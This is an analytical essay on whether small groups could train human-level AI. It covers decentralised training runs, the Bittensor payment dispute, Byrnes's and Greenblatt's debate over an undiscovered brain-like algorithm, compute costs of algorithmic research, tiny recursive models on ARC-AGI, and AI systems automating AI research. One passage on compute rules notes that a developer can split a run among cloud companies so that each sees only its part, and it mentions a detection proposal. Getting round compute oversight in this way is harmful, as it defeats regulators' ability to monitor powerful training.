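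Better methods for training across distant sites also help frontier AI companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one company could link 23 data centres with 4,800 kilometres of its own optical fibre and train a model using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. The company could add the fibre and its equipment for less than 1% of the cost of building the sites, while a peer network has to use the connections its members already have.

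### Growth in 2026

The 20-fold trend has not clearly continued. From 6 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2025, it would have brought the largest peer run to nearly 6 × 10²⁴ by September 2026. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI presented in March, is still the largest run whose total compute can be calculated from published figures, at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model that 0G Labs is retraining may have passed it.

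A model's size can be a very misleading guide to how much computing went into training it. Cruz calls Orion-100B, which has 100 billion weights, the largest training run of its kind that he knows of. But it ran for only about two days, on 48 A100s in five American data centres, and processed 1.1 billion tokens. That took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/700 of what was used to train Covenant-72B. Cruz's team meant the run as a test of the system and stopped it to save money.

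Frontier training runs have meanwhile grown. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates that Anthropic's Mythos, one of the strongest models of early 2026, took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. By that estimate, Mythos used about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and at Epoch AI's growth rates peer networks would need another five and a half years, until early 2032, to close the gap.

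Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that decentralised networks are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Growth up to 2025 gives this some support, but the 2026 results don't. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it seems a bit old-fashioned now.

Groups without their own data centre can also ask for donated computing. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, September 2026) announced that a foundation set up by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori had given computing to Marin, an open research project. Marin is training a sparse model that uses 23 billion weights for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. The training takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from this single donor, five times as much as Covenant-72B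 took.

### Who controls the network

A network of thousands isn't a small group in the sense of the original claim. Even Covenant-72B, which had at most 20 participants contributing at a time, exceeded the $100,000 limit. At $50 an hour each, the machines whose work the network used would have cost about $1.6 million for the whole run. Covenant-72B also wouldn't count under the Metaculus question, which set the same limit.

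The organisers of these runs, who can still be few, choose the model's design and training data, and the contributors supply machines. A network is therefore mainly a way for a small team to use other people's computers. Unlike a group with its own hardware, the team must persuade the owners to take part.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes two ways in which such a network can depend on a centre. One server may combine everybody's changes to the model, or one organisation may assign the work and keep track of the machines. As of 2025, every training system still depended on a centre in at least one of these ways. A dispute in April 2026 showed how much such dependence can matter. Covenant-72B's participants received their rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays in its own tokens. Covenant AI left Bittensor that month. The Block's *'It is decentralization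 theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling a network that was supposed to have no one in charge. According to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*, Dare said that Steeves had cut off token payments to Covenant AI's projects. Steeves denied that he could do this alone.

The dispute hurt everyone who held the tokens, whoever was right. Templar's own token, which had risen about 400% in the previous month, lost almost 63% in a day, according to The Defiant. Covenant AI had already published its model, so the model wasn't lost. But a training run in progress would have been in danger, because participants can leave when their tokens no longer cover their costs. Twenty participants who each rent machines at $50 an hour need $24,000 a day between them.

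Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to fund the network that trains it. If anyone can download the finished model, nobody has to contribute to get it, and the network can't charge much for access. The money then has to come from donors or from investors who expect the token to rise. Pluralis's plan to keep the weights inside the network would avoid this by letting the network charge for using the model. Comben quotes Markus Levin, who co-founded another decentralised network, as saying that such networks should be judged by whether they solve a problem customers will pay to fix. None of the training runs described here has shown that customers would pay enough to sustain a network thousands of times larger.

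Even so, peer networks could weaken rules that rely on large data centres or on a limit to the computing used in training. Epoch AI points out that a rule authorities can enforce only at large data centres doesn't cover models that peer networks can train. So far these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Covenant-72B would have needed 200 times as much computing to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Model counts* projects that about 30 models will have passed that level by the start of 2027. But a fixed limit covers less as methods improve, because runs below it can produce abilities that once required runs above it. A developer can also divide a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only its own part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that cloud companies check who their customers are and share information to detect this. In a network without a central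 organiser, an inspector would have no single company to ask.

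## Whether the missing piece is an algorithm

Peer networks, gaming cards and neuromorphic chips provide computing power, but people still need to know which algorithm to run on them. Some researchers believe that current methods will never produce human-level AI, however much companies spend on them, because nobody has found the right algorithm. Some people infer from this that cheap hardware won't be enough by itself, while others infer that today's hardware already suffices, so a single discovery could put human-level AI within many people's reach.

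Both conclusions can be true, because they apply to different times. Until somebody finds the algorithm, the price of a graphics card hardly matters, and afterwards it may matter a great deal. A forecaster has to multiply three probabilities:

P(small groups can train it by a given date) = P(somebody has found the algorithm) × P(modest hardware is enough for it) × P(outsiders know how it works)

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Giving all three conditions 50% produces a combined probability of 12.5%, and giving all three 90% produces 73%. John McCarthy, who thought that existing computers were already sufficient but that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, was pessimistic about the first condition and optimistic about the second.

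### The cortex as proof

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues from the human cortex that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it starts with random connections and runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere. The instructions for building the brain must fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this design, though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that people rely on one compact algorithm that can learn almost anything, rather than a separate mechanism for each skill.

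He also argues that nobody knows what the algorithm is. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into software that sees, talks and does science, but the simulations so far are toy models with no practical use.

One commenter on the essay doubts that anything is missing, and quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The brain may run something close to a known algorithm in a biological form that researchers don't recognise. The commenter adds that several newer network designs match the transformer but don't substantially beat it, which suggests that further gains come mostly from scale. If the commenter is right, neither conclusion about hardware follows, because both assume an algorithm is missing.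 Byrnes's best evidence against this view is that people need far less data than language models do, and the brain's size explains only a small part of that gap.

Byrnes argues that a simple, powerful algorithm could remain undiscovered even though it would be worth a fortune. He concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but he lists a few, including Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. A proof would earn its author a million dollars, yet the lack of one doesn't show that the proof must be long. These examples defend the idea that the algorithm is simple, but they weaken any forecast of when someone will find it, because even a simple algorithm could stay hidden for decades.

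### Thirty person-years

Byrnes guesses that it would take zero to 30 person-years of research to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence, an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

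Byrnes gives several reasons for such a low number. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go without human games. Nearly all the difficulty would come before the system was useful. Once it worked, developers could make it larger and faster, or copy it and merge what the copies had learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Byrnes argues that anyone who expects slow progress has to name an obstacle that lets the method do impressive things but holds it below superintelligence for hundreds of person-years, and he can't think of one.

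The estimate depends heavily on its starting point. Byrnes counts only the work done after the method can do valuable things that language models can't. As language models improve, that point moves closer to superintelligence, so the remaining distance shrinks even if the new method gets no easier to develop. This makes a small estimate more plausible than it sounds, but we can infer little from it about the total effort.

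### Greenblatt's slower path

The first commenter on the essay, whose objection came up earlier, was Ryan Greenblatt, whom Byrnes names in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The comment's estimate for Go also appears in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which Greenblatt (2025) published on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Byrnes asks what the obstacle would be, and Greenblatt thinks it is inefficiency. An early version of the method might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human childhood to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while. If a childhood takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, the training run would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of what Grok 4 took. A large company could do such a run immediately. A small group would have to pay about $60 million, and if the cost then fell 4.5-fold a year, it would take a little over four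 years to reach $100,000. Greenblatt himself claims only that large clusters would have a lead of more than a year.

He uses Go to estimate how much computing separates a good player from a superhuman one. During one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40. That is 1.9 standard deviations of human skill for 2.7 times the computing, or roughly four standard deviations for every tenfold increase. Greenblatt lowers this to between two and four, because comparing moments within a single run can make progress look too fast. The extra computing needed is then

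10^(standard deviations to gain / standard deviations per tenfold increase)

A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman one is about 7.5. The difference of 5.5 standard deviations takes between 24 and 560 times more computing, which Greenblatt rounds to between 30 and 300.

For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. He bases this partly on exams that people also take. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps ten to 30 times the effective computing, which counts better methods as extra computing. At his expected rate, the same improvement as in Go would take almost 40,000 times as much effective computing. If a run that reached a skilled person's level cost $100,000, a strongly superhuman system would cost between $3 million and $30 million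 at the Go rate and nearly $4 billion at the slower rate. Either way, a company would get there first. But the slower rate assumes that developers use part of each gain to run more and faster copies, so a developer who cared only about skill might need less computing.

Another commenter supports Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Evolution improves things in small steps, each useful by itself, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that each help a little. Researchers might find these parts one at a time, over years. But people don't have to follow evolution's order, so they may have nothing that works until they add the last part, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until it is complete.

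Byrnes replies that a half-finished brain-like system would work too badly to attract attention, so the years of partial progress would come before his 30 person-years begin. He also doubts that developers could make a weak version useful sooner by adding imitation. Training a language model on a sentence makes the model more likely to write that sentence in the same situation, whereas a person who hears a strange claim may ask what the speaker means. Byrnes thinks a reflex to repeat the claim would get in the way of understanding it. Greenblatt answers that people learn a lot from others, whatever one calls it, and that a brain-like system would probably do better if it also trained on the best human data with 10²⁶ FLOP.

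Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played decently until a better method overtook them. Greenblatt points out that this comparison counts against someone discovering the new method in a basement. If language models are like those programs, they will be able to do a substantial share of human work before the new method arrives, and the new method will then use vast computing resources to overtake people.

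They also disagree about how quickly people find the efficient version of an idea. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed many years of research to get this far. Byrnes estimates the gains since 2018 at less than tenfold, excluding the transformer and the correction of 2022, and takes this low figure as weak evidence that researchers soon get close to the best version of a method. The reply *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that one new training method, Muon, saves about a factor of two by itself. It also finds a more than tenfold saving on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, in a comparison of open models from 2021 onwards. Some of that saving may come from better training text, which Byrnes counts separately.

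Greenblatt mainly addresses who gets there first, and says less about whether small groups eventually follow. He accepts that a gaming card might one day be able to train a superintelligence, but he objects to the idea that this would happen without warning.

### What the search costs

A small group can make the discovery only if the search fits its budget. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The last column converts his figures into the time one RTX 4090 would need at full 32-bit speed.

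| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP for the experiments | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | adjusts the weights in training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 days |
| Transformer | type of network | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 days |
| RMSNorm | keeps values in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 19 days |
| FlashAttention | uses the chip's memory better | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3 months |

The transformer, the most important innovation in current language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if developers had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. A quarter used almost no computation, though some of these needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a model over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

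Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each innovation built on, and most of the later runs that showed whether it still worked in larger models. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue until 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1 million of rented computing, ten times a small group's limit.

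Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used company accounts to estimate how much of three companies' spending on research computing went into the final training runs of released models. The estimate gives an idea of what the failed experiments cost.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
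| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar OpenAI spent on a final run, it spent more than nine on experiments, generated data and models it never released. If a small group had the same proportions, the $60,000 run for a childhood at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would bring its total spending to between $270,000 and $630,000. The first group to succeed would then need more than modest hardware, but the second might not. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who knows what works can skip much of the exploration. MiniMax spent a higher share on final runs, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, so they call the evidence inconclusive. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain because, according to Epoch AI, it rests on documents from September 2024 that include projections for the rest of the year.

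A small experiment can fail to show an idea's value. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, but it was already clear in small runs. By contrast, the 2022 correction, a better balance between a model's size and its data, made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it took a series of large runs. Epoch AI likewise found that the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most work best at scale. DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips and still used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final run, about a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. A small group could easily discover an idea like the transformer, but it might discard one whose benefits appear only in a run it can't afford.

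Economists describe this dependence with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a lack of chips. A standard formula is

research output = (½ × computing^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The equal weights are only an example. With computing and labour both starting at 1, output changes as follows:

| σ | Ten times the labour, same computing | Same labour, a tenth of the computing |
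|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.43 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies. In their main model, researchers can largely replace chips. Their second model accounts for the rising cost of experiments near the size of the leading models. In that model σ is close to zero, so even clever researchers achieve little with few chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data and don't claim to have settled the question. Both estimates also come from companies that mostly improve language models. If Byrnes is right that the new algorithm needs only a gaming card, a small group could run full-scale experiments on one, and even a σ of zero wouldn't hold the group back.

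Cheap hardware might therefore help people find the algorithm. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* calculates that a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers could then test many ideas at that scale for the first time. The commenter puts the chance of human-level AI within ten years at about 20%, even if progress in language models stalls. Another commenter objects that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's algorithm, and that the computing needed may be much closer to what evolution used than to one lifetime's worth.

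Barnett concludes that limits on computing are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight or governments combine them with other rules. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and he considers regulating them too unlikely to be worth discussing.

### Tiny networks and grid puzzles

Recent work on ARC-AGI, a benchmark the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, shows what small-scale research can find. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind.

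*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network with 27 million weights that handles these puzzles, as well as Sudoku and mazes, after training on only 1,000 examples. Its developers took the idea from the brain. One part of the network works slowly on the overall plan while another works quickly on details, and the developers credited the results to this hierarchy. The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, published its own analysis, *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI*, in August 2025. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), later analyses suggest that the gains may come largely from recurrence, which means running the network repeatedly on its own output.

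The Tiny Recursive Model supports that explanation, since it drops the hierarchy and does well with only 7 million weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains how it works. The model starts with the question x, a first answer y and a set of working notes z:

1. The network updates z several times, using x, y and the current z.
2. It then updates the answer y, using y and z.
3. It repeats both steps up to 16 times, so it can correct errors in earlier answers.

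An even smaller program, CompressARC, looks for the most compact description of a puzzle. The table compares both with commercial models from May 2025. The scores for the small networks come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) and *ARC Prize 2025*, and those for the commercial models come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The two sets of scores may not be based on exactly the same puzzles.

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
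|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20–34% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 | unpublished | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| o4-mini (medium) | unpublished | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3 (medium) | unpublished | 53.0% | 3.0% |

*ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as little more than noise, so the Tiny Recursive Model was the only one of these systems with a meaningful score on the harder puzzles. The model takes up 14 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

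*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that such a model needs far more computation than its few weights suggest. If the network updates its notes six times in each round, 16 rounds take 112 passes, which is as much arithmetic as one pass through a network with nearly 800 million weights. The program also solves many rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle and chooses among the answers by vote. For 1,000 copies of a 900-cell grid, this takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 17 seconds on an RTX 4090 at full speed, so a hobbyist can still run it.

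The results show that people with small budgets can still find methods that beat far larger systems at one kind of task, but not that these methods lead to general intelligence. A network trained on coloured grids can't read a sentence or use what it learned from Sudoku to plan a trip. The two models also show how easily researchers can misjudge why a system works. The first model's developers presented it as evidence for brain-like design, but the second did well without the part that was supposed to matter.

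Progress in this area is quick and public, much as Byrnes describes. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists more than ten papers on models in this family. But Byrnes also expects the winning method to look niche until shortly before it succeeds, so a good score on one benchmark neither supports nor undermines his forecast.

### Language models since then

Large companies' models have since overtaken the small networks on these puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes the jump to near-human scores on ARC-AGI-1 to computing during the test, which lets a system reason at length or try many solutions. The average online worker in one study solved 77% of the public puzzles. In July 2026, ARC Prize measured 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A third version of the benchmark came out in March 2026, and the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6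 Astra had reached 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup.

Other researchers share Byrnes's view that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a system trained to predict text doesn't learn enough about how the physical world behaves to plan in it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that such systems are unreliable on problems that differ from their training data. ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar, so the rise in scores from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months counts against a strong version of Marcus's claim, though less so if developers trained their models on similar puzzles. The scores are little evidence against LeCun's claim, because the grid puzzles don't involve the physical world.

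Byrnes expects language models to have trouble going far beyond what people already know, because they get most of their power from copying human text. He contrasts them with deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to learn from and created a sign language of their own. A language model that had never seen a grammatical sentence wouldn't start producing any. Companies now also train their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not a person wrote them. Byrnes doesn't think this will be enough, but he says he won't argue the point and expects events to settle it quite soon.

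Byrnes's standard is an AI that builds a company with $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and no benchmark comes close to testing that. The 2026 results therefore don't refute him, though they make it more likely than it was in 2025 that language models, perhaps with some additions, will reach human level first. If they do, the missing algorithm would affect the price of human-level AI more than the date it first arrives. The first system would come from a huge training run, and small groups would have to wait for costs to fall or for somebody to publish the weights.

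### AI systems as the discoverers

AI systems may take over the search. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt imagines a company whose AI systems have just become able to do all its AI research. He guesses that it could run 20,000 copies at once, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person and each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. Together they would do the work of a million such researchers. His median estimate is that within a year they would find improvements equivalent to a millionfold increase in computing.

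If the same improvements could reduce training compute instead, a human-level system that needed 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods would need 10²¹ to 10²², which a small group could rent for between $1,000 and $10,000. But much of the saving might apply only to very large runs, as the transformer's growing advantage did. The AI researchers would also have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. If σ is close to zero, a million of them would achieve little more than the people they replaced. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later attempt to model such a takeoff, explicitly leaves out this bottleneck. Patel, who debated Greenblatt in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, says he has long been sceptical because of the need for ever more chips and the need for data from human experts.

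Byrnes doubts that language models will make the discovery. He expects them to remain useful tools, like programming software or a search engine. He says his worries would be much the same if he were wrong, because they concern what happens after the discovery. For small groups, however, it matters who makes it. An academic who published the algorithm would give it to everyone at once, whereas a company whose own systems found it could keep it secret, perhaps for long enough to build something far more powerful. A government might help protect the secret, but Byrnes recalls that an algorithm once spread despite US export restrictions, which were later ruled unconstitutional.
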